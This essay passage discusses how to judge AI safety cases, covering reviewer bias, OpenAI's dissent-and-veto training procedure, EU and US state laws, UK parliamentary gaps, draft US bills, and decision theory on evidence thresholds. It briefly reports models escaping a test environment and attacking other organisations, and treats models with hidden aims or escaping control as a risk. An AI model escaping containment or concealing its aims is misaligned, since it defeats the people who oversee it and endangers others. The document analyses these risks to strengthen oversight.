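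Authors' confidence in a safety case is evidence that the system is safe only if they would have been less confident had it been unsafe. The Nimrod aircraft was unsafe, yet the people who wrote its safety case were sure it was safe. To meet this test, authors have to be willing to change their minds if they find a problem, and they have to have done work that could reveal one. A methodical search for reasons to doubt the argument is one way to do that work.

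### When AI writes the argument

Until recently, the difficulty of writing a convincing safety case was a modest safeguard. Where the evidence had a gap, the text tended to be vague, and an author struggling to write that part might notice why. AI systems can now write very persuasive prose on demand. In experiments, they have out-argued skilled human debaters and done better than professional canvassers at raising donations.

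Neither task is much like reviewing a safety case, and a reviewer with the test logs and a few weeks should be harder to persuade than a potential donor. Still, if a model can produce an equally convincing case for a safe system and an unsafe one, then the fact that a case convinces its readers, or the people who asked for it, has a likelihood ratio close to 1 and is little evidence that the system is safe. People who let a model draft their safety case may also skip the thinking that Lord Cullen considered the purpose of writing one. But a developer can just as easily ask a model for the best argument that its system is unsafe. That would be an easy way to start following Leveson's advice, provided that somebody reads the result with an open mind.

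### How OpenAI tries to correct for its own bias

Much can depend on whose belief counts when people inside a company disagree about safety. The Straits Times' *OpenAI ignored employees who warned it wasn't doing enough about security* (September 2026) reports that two OpenAI employees emailed top executives about security months before the company's models escaped from a test environment and attacked other organisations. The executives reportedly told them that the tests had to move as quickly as possible so that the models could come out on time. OpenAI says it is committed to safety and acts promptly on reported problems. If the report is right, some people at the company were not convinced and had no power to stop the tests.

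The day before that report appeared, OpenAI published *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, a set of guidelines that would give some doubters more power. OpenAI says developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier run of reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from scores on its own attempts at tasks. Ideally the documentation would amount to a safety case. The company calls this "an aspirational north star" and acknowledges that it will be hard to make such cases as rigorous as those for aviation or nuclear power.

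A Chinese news report on the guidelines, by 卜, in *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, describes the procedure:

1. The training team writes a safety case covering how it trains the model to behave well, how it contains the model and how it monitors it.
2. Another team member writes a dissenting report, which looks for holes in the case and gives a separate assessment of the risk.
3. The training team replies.
4. Senior leaders review the case. They include the head of research or a vice-president, the head of safety and the chief scientist, and any one of them can veto the run.

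Training also pauses automatically if nobody acknowledges a high-priority safety alert within a set time. The company should have a plan for pausing every affected run if it discovers something that might invalidate the safety case, such as a new security vulnerability. The senior leader in charge of a run is accountable for its safety case, and the company considers safety in performance reviews. OpenAI is still putting these guidelines into practice and expects them to change.

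The dissenting report deals most directly with confirmation bias, because it gives one person the goal that Leveson recommends. It would also make a bad result harder to explain away. If the Deepwater Horizon crew had needed to defend the bladder effect in writing to someone whose job was to doubt it, the theory might not have lasted long. The veto means that a reviewer with serious doubts doesn't need to win over the others, whereas the two employees needed to win over their executives. The automatic pause makes stopping the default when nobody responds, although acknowledging an alert takes much less effort than investigating it.

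One remaining weakness is that the dissenter starts after the case is complete, when the team has already committed itself to a conclusion. Bloomfield and Rushby make the same complaint about external reviewers, who usually arrive towards the end. The dissenter also depends largely on the training team's evidence, and can point out that a test could not have detected a problem without knowing what a better test would have found.

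The vetoes could all fail together, like the safety valves in the factory hall. Three reviewers who each had a 30% chance of missing a fatal flaw would all miss it only 2.7% of the time if their mistakes were independent. But if they all read the same summary, and it played down the doubts as happened with Columbia's managers, they might all miss it close to 30% of the time. The company also decides who holds these posts, and once a post carries a veto, executives who want training to continue have a reason to fill it with someone who will rarely use it.

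Holding leaders responsible for a safety case in their performance reviews could motivate them to make the argument stronger, but it could also motivate them to just make it look stronger. It may take years for anyone to find out which they did.

Above all, everyone who judges the case under this procedure works for OpenAI. They share its deadlines, many of its assumptions and its interest in finishing the run. The guidelines give internal oversight bodies access to the safety case and give auditors enough access to check it, but 卜 mentions no veto for either.

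The dismissals of autumn 2026 show why it matters who employs a safety case's critics. Korbak and colleagues write in a letter that the way OpenAI fired them has left former colleagues afraid to speak. OpenAI has defended its decision, alleging a "breach of trust" (CBS News, *OpenAI defends firing AI safety researchers over alleged "breach of trust"*, 2026). The letter describes disputes about contacts with outside organisations and access to an executive's email, and does not say that anyone was fired for criticising a safety case. But an employee who has to write a dissenting report without knowing what the company will tolerate may well soften the criticism. The letter asks OpenAI to set clear rules for working with outsiders and to keep its promise to bring in third-party auditors, who would at least have a different employer.

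## Is it enough to meet a regulator's requirements?

A regulator does not share the developer's deadlines or its interest in finishing a training run, so a standard that the regulator sets and checks avoids much of the problem of trusting the people who wrote the safety case. Whether meeting that standard shows that a system is safe depends on what the regulator requires.

A regulator can write prescriptive rules, which specify what a company must do, or goal-based rules, which specify what it must achieve and leave it to choose the means and argue that they work. For a factory, "fit a sprinkler in every room larger than 50 square metres" is prescriptive, and "make sure everyone can get out alive in a fire" is goal-based. Anyone with a tape measure can check the sprinkler rule, but checking the escape goal takes someone who understands fires, and two competent inspectors might disagree about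 the same building. An AI regulator could likewise require developers to run a named set of hacking exercises before release, or to keep cyber risk acceptable and show how they have done so. A safety case is the natural way for developers to show that they have met the goal-based requirement.

### Why British oil platforms needed safety cases

On 6 July 1988, a maintenance crew on the Piper Alpha oil platform in the North Sea removed a safety valve from one of two pumps and put a temporary cover over the opening. That evening the other pump broke down, and the night shift started the first pump without knowing its valve was missing. Gas condensate leaked out and exploded, and the blast went through walls designed to stop fire, not explosions. The gas pipelines from neighbouring platforms then burst, and 167 people died in the disaster.

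The Piper Alpha oil platform had fire pumps that could start automatically, but the crew had switched them to manual to protect divers from the water intakes, and nobody could reach them after the explosion. The platform would still have met a rule requiring fire pumps. The danger came from how the pumps, divers, walls, pipelines and shift handovers affected each other, and a list of required equipment is a poor way to find that kind of problem.

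Lord Cullen investigated the disaster on the Piper Alpha oil platform. A government inspector had visited the platform weeks earlier and found little to criticise, and Cullen concluded that such inspections were too superficial to test whether it was safe. His 1990 report recommended that operators submit safety cases and that goals replace detailed rules where possible. Since new regulations were made in 1992, operators have needed the regulator to accept their safety case before they can run an offshore installation.

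No fire or explosion on a British platform since then has killed nearly as many people. That is encouraging, but such disasters were rare before 1988 too, and the government made other changes around the same time. One was a 1989 regulation requiring emergency shut-off valves on pipelines, a purely prescriptive rule that probably did some good.

Under the offshore system, an operator meets the requirement by persuading the regulator that its installation is safe. This is a much better test than checking that the installation has the required equipment, such as fire pumps, but a regulator's engineers can make mistakes. For example, the US Federal Aviation Administration reviewed Boeing's analysis of the 787 battery and missed the flaw in it.

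### "We followed the framework"

Developers often defend a system by pointing to a standard or framework that they followed. This is a conformance argument, and it has a simple structure:

1. We followed framework F.
2. Systems whose developers follow F are acceptably safe.
3. So our system is acceptably safe.

The conclusion follows if both premises are true. An auditor can usually check from the developer's records whether it followed F, but those records provide no evidence about whether following F makes systems safe, and the argument depends mostly on that general premise. As Buhl and colleagues point out, a developer that relies on its own framework therefore has to justify the framework too, for instance by explaining why a model that scores below the framework's capability thresholds is safe enough to release.

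A developer might try to avoid this problem by adding to F a requirement that the risk be acceptable. The general premise then becomes true by definition, but the developer must now show that its system is safe before it can show that it followed F, so the argument is no easier to make.

Aviation offers a lot of support for the idea that meeting a regulator's requirements is enough. Manufacturers build to detailed specifications, investigators publish the causes of crashes, and regulators change the rules in response. Aircraft also fly so often that accidents tend to reveal a bad rule. If every aircraft followed a design standard that left a one-in-a-million chance of disaster on each flight, there would be about a 95% chance of at least one disaster in three million flights. Airlines make more than 30 million flights a year, so they would usually discover the problem within about five weeks.

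Frontier AI has no comparable record. Suppose ten models have followed a framework and none has caused a catastrophe. Even if each model had a 25% chance of causing one, there would be about a 6% chance that none of the ten did (0.75¹⁰). Ruling out a 1% risk with the same confidence would take nearly 300 models without a catastrophe. The models would also have to be similar enough for experience with one to apply to the next, but developers change both their models and their frameworks every few months.

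*A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (Lee, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) sets out further differences. Traditional safety cases rely on clear system boundaries, stable designs and known ways of failing. Developers of large AI models discover many of the models' abilities only after training, and fine-tuning or new prompts can bring out more. A company that builds a product on somebody else's model may not know when the supplier updates it. Even if an auditor certifies a system correctly, the system could change enough within months that the certification no longer applies.

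Even in aviation, conforming to the rules does not always make a new feature safe. The American regulator certified the Boeing 737 MAX in 2017 with new software that could push the aircraft's nose down repeatedly because of a fault in a single sensor. Boeing's analysis assumed that pilots would recognise the problem and react within seconds. Two crashes killed 346 people. Boeing and the regulator maintained that the design had complied with the rules, and a congressional investigation in 2020 took this as evidence that the rules and the certification process were themselves at fault. A conformance argument is weakest for the new parts of a system, which in a frontier model are usually the parts people worry about.

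Conformance arguments are more useful for the less novel parts of an AI company's work. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* describes an information security programme that follows ISO 27001, a standard for protecting data. Many organisations have used that standard, so following it gives some reason to think that ordinary thieves will find it hard to steal the company's files. The framework also cites ISO 42001, a standard for managing AI, but an organisation can assign responsibilities clearly, keep good records and still train a dangerous model.

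### What the law requires

Three laws matter most here. None of them says how unlikely a catastrophe must be before a developer may release a model.

| Law | In force | What it mainly sets | Who writes the criteria for acceptable risk | Largest fine |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, with its code of practice | August 2025; enforceable since August 2026 | A procedure, ending in a written justification | The developer, though the EU's AI Office can challenge them | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
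| California's SB 53 | January 2026 | Disclosure, and a duty to follow one's own published framework | The developer | $1 million per violation |
| New York's RAISE Act | January 2027 | Mostly disclosure, as in California | The developer | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |

The EU comes closest to requiring a safety case. The AI Act requires developers of the most powerful general-purpose models to evaluate them, assess and reduce "systemic" risks, report serious incidents and protect the models from theft. Under the code of practice, which sets out steps for meeting these duties, a developer writes its own criteria for how much of each systemic risk it will accept, assesses the model against them with a safety margin, and goes ahead only if it finds the risk acceptable. It must also write down why. The code is voluntary, but a developer that signs it is presumed to comply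 with the Act, while one that doesn't sign has to show compliance another way.

An oil company has to wait for the regulator to accept its safety case, whereas an AI developer in the EU sends in its report and can release the model without approval. The AI Office can step in afterwards, and since August 2026 it has had the power to demand documents, run its own evaluations and request corrective measures, which can include withdrawing the model. That gives the developer a reason to write a justification that would hold up if the office challenged it.

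It is much less clear how good the justification has to be. Martino Lena (2026) argues in *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices* that the code leaves developers a lot of room to decide what counts as adequate. For example, when OpenAI tested GPT-6 Astra for dangerous capabilities, the model sometimes refused to do a task. OpenAI counted each refusal as a success, on the cautious assumption that the model could have done the task. A developer that counted refusals as failures would report lower scores, and an outsider might mistake this difference in scoring for a difference in what the two models can do.

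Martino Lena wants the AI Office to publish a list of the points at which developers have to make such judgements, so that each developer must say what it chose and why. This would make safety claims easier to compare. The list would not settle which choices are good enough, and it isn't meant to, because Martino Lena considers fixed safety standards overly optimistic when the technology moves so fast. But the AI Office will have to decide this in individual cases if it ever wants to reject a justification.

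OpenAI's governance framework, which it uses for both California and the EU, shows what a developer can produce under these laws. The company sorts model capabilities into risk tiers that it wrote itself, and decides whether a model has reached a tier by "a holistic judgment based on the totality of available evidence". It has tiers for cyberattacks, for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and for loss of control. It has no tiers yet for the fourth category, harmful manipulation, and calls its approach there exploratory. OpenAI also keeps a separate Preparedness Framework, which covers cases where its own practices go beyond what the law requires, so it doesn't treat meeting the legal requirements as enough for safety.

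SB 53 requires less than the EU code. A large developer must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk, follow it, publish a summary of its risk assessments when it releases a new model, and report critical safety incidents to the state. The law defines a catastrophe as a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or does more than $1 billion of damage, but it is much vaguer about probability, covering any risk that is "foreseeable and material".

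The developer must keep the promises in its framework, but it also writes them, and can change them if it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days. This rewards vague promises, because a company that promises to run a particular test before every release breaks the law if it skips one, while a company that promises "appropriate" measures will hardly ever be in clear breach. The $1 million fine is also small. The law's main duties apply only to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue, so the fine is less than 0.2% of revenue for even the smallest of them.

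SB 53 does not set a level of safety, but it would be unfair to criticise it only for that, since its supporters meant it to produce evidence for better laws later. In *Trust but Verify*, Singer, Bateman and colleagues (2026) describe a dilemma for lawmakers, who may lock in bad policies if they act too early and leave people exposed to serious risks if they wait. Under SB 53, companies design their own practices and disclose the evidence behind them, and the state gets some power to check what they say. This is a sensible way to learn about a new technology, but because companies design their own practices, compliance with SB 53 is very weak evidence of how dangerous a model is.

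New York's legislature went further in June 2025, when it passed a version of the RAISE Act that would have forbidden developers to release a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. That rule was goal-based, and a court would eventually have had to decide what "unreasonable" meant. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act in December 2025 after agreeing on amendments that removed the ban and brought the act close to California's law. A new office in the state's financial regulator will oversee developers, who will have to report safety incidents within 72 hours. Illinois has a similar framework.

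The developer in the water-company example could have complied with all three laws. It could have published an honest account of its thresholds and test results. The duty to report incidents would have helped only after the attackers had broken in.

### What fixed requirements do well and badly

Requirements still have advantages over a free-form argument. A developer that knows the rules before training can plan and budget for them, and doesn't have to guess which official will read its case. If every developer runs the same exercises under the same conditions, outsiders can compare two models, or notice that this year's model is more dangerous than last year's. These comparisons are much harder when safety cases rest on different arguments.

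Fixed requirements are also easier to enforce. A court can establish that a company skipped a test or filed a report late. But to show that a company's overall judgement was unreasonable, the regulator needs experts who know the model as well as the company's own, and there may not be any.

A legal requirement also makes it easier for employees to argue for precautions. The two OpenAI employees who emailed executives about security had to convince them that extra precautions were worth a delay. If the law had required those precautions, the employees would only have had to point out that OpenAI and its competitors all had to take them.

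Companies sometimes fill in forms without thinking about the danger. This is the usual objection to fixed lists, but it happens under goal-based rules too. The Nimrod safety case was supposed to be an argument about a particular aircraft, yet the people who wrote it still treated it as a matter of filling in forms. When a regulator demands any kind of document, a busy company will find someone to produce it, and a busy regulator may check little more than that it has arrived. The safeguard is a reviewer with the time and knowledge to ask awkward questions.

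Ageing is a more serious problem for lists. Once a test is compulsory, developers have a reason to train their models to do well on it, and questions that leak into the training data are no longer a useful test. The laws' definitions age too. The EU presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training used more than 10²⁵ computing operations, and SB 53 applies to models above 10²⁶. As training methods improve, developers can reach the same capabilities with less computing power, so a fixed threshold will miss more of the dangerous models each year. OpenAI notes that its Preparedness Framework, unlike the document it wrote for regulators, does not depend on such legal thresholds. California requires a state department to review SB 53's definitions every year and recommend changes, which take effect only if the legislature passes them.

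A goal such as "keep the risk of catastrophe acceptable" doesn't go out of date in this way, but it is hard to predict what a regulator will accept as meeting it. Combining a goal with specific tests works better than using either alone. A regulator could require a short list of tests as a minimum, revise the list without waiting for new legislation, and still make the developer argue that the model is safe against dangers the list doesn't cover.

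### The gaps the House of Commons committee found

Britain, where safety cases began, has none of these kinds of law for frontier AI. AISI tests models with the developers' permission and is not a regulator. *Guardrails for growth*, a November 2026 report by the House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, listed ten gaps in the country's arrangements.

Three of the gaps concern the standard. Britain has no definition of acceptable harms or risk thresholds, no requirement for evidence of safety before release, and no independent verification of developers' safety claims. Another four concern powers over developers: to access models, to control training and internal use, to make companies report incidents, and to restrict or halt deployment. The committee also found weak safeguards for irreversible releases, inadequate arrangements for liability and redress, and too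 little protection for whistleblowers.

Filling only some of these gaps would not help much. If Parliament required evidence of safety but set no threshold, each developer would choose what its evidence had to show, as developers do now in the EU. If it set a threshold but gave officials no access to models, they would have to take the developer's word that a model met it. Martino Lena notes that Anthropic did not let AISI test Mythos 5.1 before release, and under a voluntary system AISI could do nothing about it. Before taking evidence from the companies, the committee asked in *Meta, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic invited to appear before Business Committee* (2026) whether the companies should be allowed to decide which models are powerful enough to need independent testing.

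The committee disagrees with the approach in Brussels and Sacramento to who should set the standard. It holds that the government, accountable to Parliament, must ultimately decide which risks society should accept. A strong argument for this is that a developer gets most of the profit from releasing a model but bears only a small part of any harm, so it will tend to accept more risk than the public would. But ministers know less about the models than developers do and could easily choose a threshold that nobody knows how to measure. One way to divide the work is for the government to decide how much risk is acceptable and for the developer to show that its model stays within that limit.

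The committee recommends combining specific legislation for known risks with a goal-based rule, a statutory duty on developers to prevent harm. But most leading developers are in the United States and China, and people can keep using a model with public weights whatever a British regulator decides. The committee is therefore also gathering evidence on an international convention, which it hopes Britain can help secure during its G20 presidency in 2027.

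### Proposals in the United States

The United States has no comparable federal law either, but in October 2026 Politico reported that Anthropic had been showing lawmakers a draft of one. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026) summarises the draft, under which independent evaluators would register with the Commerce Department and periodically examine AI companies and their models. If they found an imminent risk of a kind listed in the bill, they would have to tell the department within 72 hours of finishing their assessment. The companies could pay the evaluators as long as the payment did not depend on the results, but an evaluator that wanted repeat business would still have a reason to be lenient.

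Under the draft, the government could block a model only if it posed a foreseeable and imminent risk of more than $1 billion in damage, or of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people. The risk would also have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control. This puts the burden of proof on the government, whereas a safety case regime requires the developer to show that a model is safe before releasing it.

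The difference matters most when the danger is uncertain. The model with a 5% probability of a hidden aim had about a 2.5% probability of causing a catastrophe within a year. Its developer could not honestly argue that the risk was very low. But officials would struggle to prove that a catastrophe was imminent when the model probably had no hidden aim, so the draft would let the developer release it. A high bar for intervention protects companies from arbitrary bans, and a government could abuse a lower one. With a risk this large, though, if officials have to wait until a catastrophe is imminent, they may be too late to prevent it.

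Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, called Anthropic's draft AI bill much weaker than the FRONTIER Act, a rival bill from Representatives Obernolte and Trahan, and argued that it might make a dangerous release legally harder to prevent than it is now. The draft would also override some state AI laws. Anthropic's head of federal affairs replied that the draft left out some things the company would like to see in law, partly because they were too new to put into legal language (quoted in Mowshowitz, 2026, *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*). Mowshowitz was not reassured, since a draft that a company gives to lawmakers tends to become the starting point for negotiation. Anthropic has said it will revise the bill, according to Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after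 a safety backlash*.

Six weeks after the leak, Anthropic's chief executive asked for considerably more. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, proposes legislation built on five principles:

- risk assessment requirements
- testing and auditing
- evaluators embedded in AI companies
- speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build their successors without people
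- pacing the frontier of AI as a whole

Amodei would also let the government block risky training, and would have companies wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. He opposes a general pause. Anthropic has voluntarily begun working with embedded evaluators.

Under the existing laws, an official who reads a finished report sees only what the company chose to put in it. Embedded evaluators could fix this weakness, because with an employee's access they could also look at abandoned tests and odd transcripts. They could also object before the team has committed itself to a conclusion. Their options if they get a bad answer depend on whether the law gives anyone the power to stop the work, and on what grounds.

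The plan's prospects are uncertain. Stanton (2026) reports in *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight* that federal legislation has largely stalled under the Republicans, and although the Democrats take control of Congress in January 2027, the White House may well resist. Terry (2026), in *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI*, describes a chilly reception outside Anthropic.

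The waiting period is the most prescriptive part of the plan and would be the easiest to enforce, because a regulator would need little more than the dates and a record of what the model had worked on. But a developer would comply whether it spent the 90 days looking for hidden aims in the new model or just left the model idle.

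## What rule should engineers follow if they cannot observe safety directly?

A waiting period is easy to follow, but people want developers to release only systems that are in fact safe. Nobody can look at a model and see whether it is safe, so a developer given that instruction would not know what to do differently. Engineers need a decision rule, meaning a test they can apply with the information they have, and a way to tell a good rule from a bad one. Moral philosophers have worked on a version of this problem, because nobody can see all the consequences of an act before choosing it.

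### What makes an act right, and how to choose one

Act-utilitarianism is the theory that an act is right if no alternative would do more good overall. Critics objected that nobody could use it, since nobody can work out every effect of every option. Bales (1971), in *Act-utilitarianism*, replied that these critics had failed to separate an account of what makes acts right, which philosophers often call a criterion, from a procedure for making decisions. A theory can give the correct criterion and still be a terrible way to choose acts.

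In *Alienation, Consequentialism, and the Demands of Morality*, Railton (1984) describes a tennis player so obsessed with winning that he plays badly. When a professional tells him to think about the game instead, his play improves, though he still wants to win. Railton concludes that a criterion does not by itself tell people how to deliberate. Which procedure they should use, and when, is an empirical question.

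Engineers can follow a procedure such as "Deploy only if the safety case survives this review at this threshold." Everyone else can judge that procedure by how well it serves the aim, which is to deploy only if the system is safe in fact. The aim is a criterion, and engineers can't follow it as an instruction because they can't observe safety directly.

Some rules are easy to follow but are poor guides to whether a system is safe. Lee and colleagues describe a developer who infers that a new language model is safe because it does at least as well on safety benchmarks as two earlier versions, which people have used safely for over a year. Anyone with the scores could apply this rule. But past results cannot guarantee future behaviour, and the new model may be capable of new kinds of harm that the old benchmarks would miss.

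Hooker's *The Role(s) of Rules in Consequentialist Ethics* argues that even people who judge acts by their consequences should prescribe a decision procedure dominated by rules, which counts against weighing the benefits and drawbacks of each release as it comes. One reason, given by Railton, is that human reasoning is prone to many biases, so people who try to assess the outcome every time may act rightly less often. Railton's examples include a timid employee who knows that if he deliberates about asking for a raise, he will lose his nerve. A company deciding about a model a week before its launch has the opposite weakness, because it is likely to talk itself into going ahead. It can guard against this by choosing the threshold before it sees the results.

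If a company's leaders are free to release a model that failed because this time seems different, they don't really have a rule. But they should be free to stop the release of a model that passed if the safety team has found something alarming that the rule did not anticipate.

### The doctor and the three drugs

In 1991, Frank Jackson published a counterexample to the rule that people who can't tell which option is best should choose the one most likely to be best. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Decision-Making Under Uncertainty* sets it out in full. A doctor, Jill, has to treat John for a skin complaint that is troublesome but not serious. Drug A will very probably relieve it without curing it. One of drugs B and C will cure John completely and the other will kill him, but Jill can't tell which is which.

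Jill should prescribe drug A. The encyclopedia shows why by giving a complete cure a value of 100, partial relief 90 and John's death −100. If B and C are equally likely to be the cure, the expected value of prescribing either is

0.5 × 100 + 0.5 × (−100) = 0

while the expected value of drug A is 90. But Jill also knows that drug A is not the best drug, because either B or C would cure John. So she is right to choose the one option that she can be sure is not the best in fact.

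The model with a 5% probability of a hidden aim is another example. Releasing it is probably best, since there is a 95% probability that it has no such aim. A developer following the rule "release any model that is probably safe" would therefore release it and accept about a 2.5% chance of catastrophe in the first year.

Releasing a model only to a few closely monitored customers might be like choosing drug A. A full release would be better if the model has no hidden aim, and no release would be better if it has one. The developer therefore knows that a limited release is not the best option, but may still be right to choose it. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) suggests that making developers prove safety in advance could encourage such phased releases. The comparison fails if the model could do great harm even with a few customers, because drug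 A could not kill John. For some models, the only option as safe as drug A may be not to release them.

According to Mason (2013), in *Objectivism and Prospectivism About Rightness*, the philosopher Fred Feldman disagrees with Jackson's conclusion. Feldman discusses a case with the same structure and insists that the doctor ought to prescribe whatever would in fact be best. Jackson replies that a fact can guide people's choices only if it is in some way "present to the agent's mind", and Jill does not know which drug is best.

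Mason agrees with Jackson about Jill but doubts this argument, because whether an instruction guides anyone depends on who receives it. Almost anybody can follow an instruction to put one foot in front of the other until they reach the door, but only a very wise person can follow an instruction to balance magnanimity and justice correctly. Mason also discusses Holly Smith's example of a doctor, Harry, who must choose between three treatments without knowing how likely each is to go wrong. Telling Harry to do whatever is best given the probabilities doesn't help him much.

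Many AI developers are in Harry's position. If a team can't work out what its evidence shows, it can't follow the rule "release the model only if it is safe" or the more practical-sounding rule "release it only if the evidence shows that the risk is acceptable".

### A rule that a developer uses

Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) sets a rule for deciding whether the risk from the company's most capable models is acceptable. Google defines "critical capability levels", at which a model could pose a heightened risk of severe harm if nobody took precautions. It also tracks lower levels for some risks. If Google's assessment indicates that a model has reached no level of either kind, it will deem the risk acceptable. If a model has reached the critical level for misuse in cyberattacks, for example, Google will deem the remaining risk of an external release acceptable only if it judges,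 informed by a safety case, that its safeguards have made the risk of harm acceptable, and if the model's weights are secure enough. Google DeepMind (2025) described an earlier version in which general release would go ahead only if a corporate governance body approved the safety case.

Google can follow this rule because the rule depends on what Google concludes, not on a risk that nobody can observe. It is less clear what would make Google conclude that a model had failed. Google acknowledges that its assessments will often involve "some level of subjective analysis". The weights should meet a recommended level of security, but it is also enough if Google otherwise judges that their security is adequate, or that the benefits of publishing them outweigh the risks. Two careful teams could apply the rule to the same model and reach opposite decisions. Outsiders can't easily tell how good such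 a rule is, because the number of mistakes depends so much on who applies it.

### Comparing two rules

Suppose that developers want to release 1,000 AI systems, of which 900 are safe and 100 are not. (All numbers in this example are invented.) Under Rule A, which is lenient, reviewers approve 95% of the safe systems and 60% of the unsafe ones. Under Rule B, which is strict, they approve 70% of the safe systems and 10% of the unsafe ones.

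| | Rule A (lenient) | Rule B (strict) |
|---|---|---|
| Safe systems approved | 855 | 630 |
| Safe systems refused | 45 | 270 |
| Unsafe systems approved | 60 | 10 |
| Unsafe systems refused | 40 | 90 |
| Correct decisions | 895 | 720 |

Rule B can be the better rule even though reviewers make many more correct decisions under Rule A. Railton points out that when the stakes differ from one decision to the next, people choosing between ways of acting should count the gains and losses, not just how often they act rightly. Switching from Rule A to Rule B prevents 50 unsafe approvals but refuses 225 more safe systems. Since 225 / 50 = 4.5, Rule B is better if approving an unsafe system does more than 4.5 times as much harm as refusing a safe one.

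If an unsafe approval is bad enough, Rule B is too lenient as well. Rule B approves 630 safe systems and 10 unsafe ones, a ratio of 63 to 1. So if an unsafe approval is more than 63 times as bad as a wrongful refusal, refusing every system is better than using Rule B. An unsafe approval could easily be that much worse for a system that might kill thousands of people. Developers of such systems would need a better review, in which reviewers could catch nearly all the unsafe systems without refusing most of the safe ones.

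The choice also depends on how common unsafe systems are. If only 10 of the 1,000 were unsafe, switching to Rule B would prevent 5 unsafe approvals and turn away about 248 more safe systems. The switch would then be justified only if an unsafe approval were at least about 50 times as bad as a wrongful refusal. Two people who agree on how bad each mistake is can therefore disagree about the rule because one of them thinks unsafe systems are rare.

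### How much evidence is enough

A developer cannot learn from testing whether an unsafe approval is 4 times or 400 times as bad as a wrongful refusal. Rudner (1953), in *The Scientist Qua Scientist Makes Value Judgments*, argued that judgements like this are part of science. Evidence never completely verifies a hypothesis, so a scientist who accepts one has to decide that the evidence is strong enough, which depends on how serious a mistake would be. Someone checking that a drug does not contain a lethal amount of a toxic ingredient should demand much more confidence than someone checking a batch of belt buckles for defects. Philosophers call the chance of such a mistake inductive risk.

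Rudner wondered how sure the Manhattan Project's scientists had to be that the first atomic bomb test would not set off an uncontrollable chain reaction, and why they thought that was sure enough. AI companies face the same question when they set a test threshold. Raising or lowering the threshold makes one kind of mistake rarer and the other more common, so the choice is not purely technical.

One objection is that scientists only need to report how probable a hypothesis is and can leave the decision to someone else. Jeffrey (1956) replied to Rudner along these lines, denying that it is the scientist's job to accept or reject hypotheses. In an AI company, the testing team would report a probability of serious harm, and the company's leaders or a regulator would decide what to do about it. This division of labour is sensible, but the leaders or the regulator would still have to make the value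 judgement.

Rudner answered that a scientist who reports a probability has accepted the hypothesis that this is the right probability. His point fits the way people test AI models. Before testers can report any number, they have to decide whether to throw out a run in which a software tool broke, and whether to count a refusal as a sign that the model could not do the task. Each choice makes them more likely either to overstate the danger or to understate it. The leaders can't correct for these choices unless the testers disclose them.

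Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, derives the amount of evidence a developer needs from the costs. Let L be the cost of releasing an unsafe model divided by the cost of an unnecessary delay, and let O be the odds, before testing, that the model is unsafe. Releasing the model has the lower expected cost only if the test results multiply those odds by no more than

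τ = 1 / (L × O)

If an unsafe release is 100 times as bad as a delay, and the model is as likely to be unsafe as not, τ is 1/100. The results then have to be at least 100 times as likely from an acceptable model as from an unsafe one.

Kaur works out how many test prompts this would take if the model gave no harmful response to any of them. It depends on how often an unsafe model does harm. In these calculations an acceptable model responds harmfully half as often as an unsafe one:

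- If an unsafe model responds harmfully to 1 prompt in 100, the developer needs 915 prompts.
- If it does so for 1 prompt in 1,000, the developer needs 9,204.
- If it does so for 1 prompt in 10,000, the developer needs 92,097.

AdvBench is a widely used set of 520 harmful requests. A model that responds harmfully to 1 prompt in 1,000 would answer all of them without a harmful response 59% of the time. The rule "release the model if it gets a clean result on AdvBench" would therefore work fairly well for common harms but very badly for rare ones. In practice the rule is somewhat worse than this, because many benchmark prompts are variations on the same few templates, and passing one makes passing the others more likely.

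Developers can get strong evidence from far fewer tests if the tests are better at distinguishing unsafe models from acceptable ones. Suppose, for illustration, that a team of expert attackers succeeds against 90% of unsafe models and 10% of acceptable ones. The team is then nine times as likely to fail against an acceptable model as against an unsafe one, so three failures by independent teams are more than enough to meet the 1/100 threshold. But if the experts also succeed against 85% of acceptable models, even five failures would leave the evidence weaker than 10 to 1. Kaur stresses that a campaign by one team counts as a single test, however many prompts the team tries.

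### Who bears the burden of proof

Evidence about an AI model's risks is often inconclusive, and when it is, whoever bears the burden of proof loses. The developer can't release the model if it bears the burden, but can if the government bears it, as in the draft bill that Anthropic showed to lawmakers.

Wasil, Clymer and colleagues (2024), in *Affirmative safety*, point out that in high-risk industries with mature methods of managing risk, the burden of proving safety lies with the developer or manufacturer. They propose the same for advanced AI. Regulators would list the kinds of risk that matter and set an acceptable level for each, and developers would have to show that each risk stays below its level. Showing that they had reduced some of the risks to some extent would not be enough. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* adds that governments would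 need the staff and expertise to check what developers tell them.

Kaur's formula helps explain why developers should bear the burden of proof in some industries and not in others. With no evidence either way, the odds that a product is unsafe stay at O, so it makes sense to release the product without proof only if O is no more than 1/L. Suppose a new photo filter has a 1-in-1,000 chance of being harmful, and releasing a harmful one would do 50 times as much harm as an unnecessary delay. The odds are then 1 to 999, well below 1/50, and demanding proof would waste time. For the model with a 5% probability of a hidden aim, the odds are 1 to 19. Its developer should have to prove that it is safe if releasing a model with the aim would, on average, do more than 19 times as much harm as delaying one without it. It surely would, since a model with the aim has an even chance of causing a catastrophe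 within a year.

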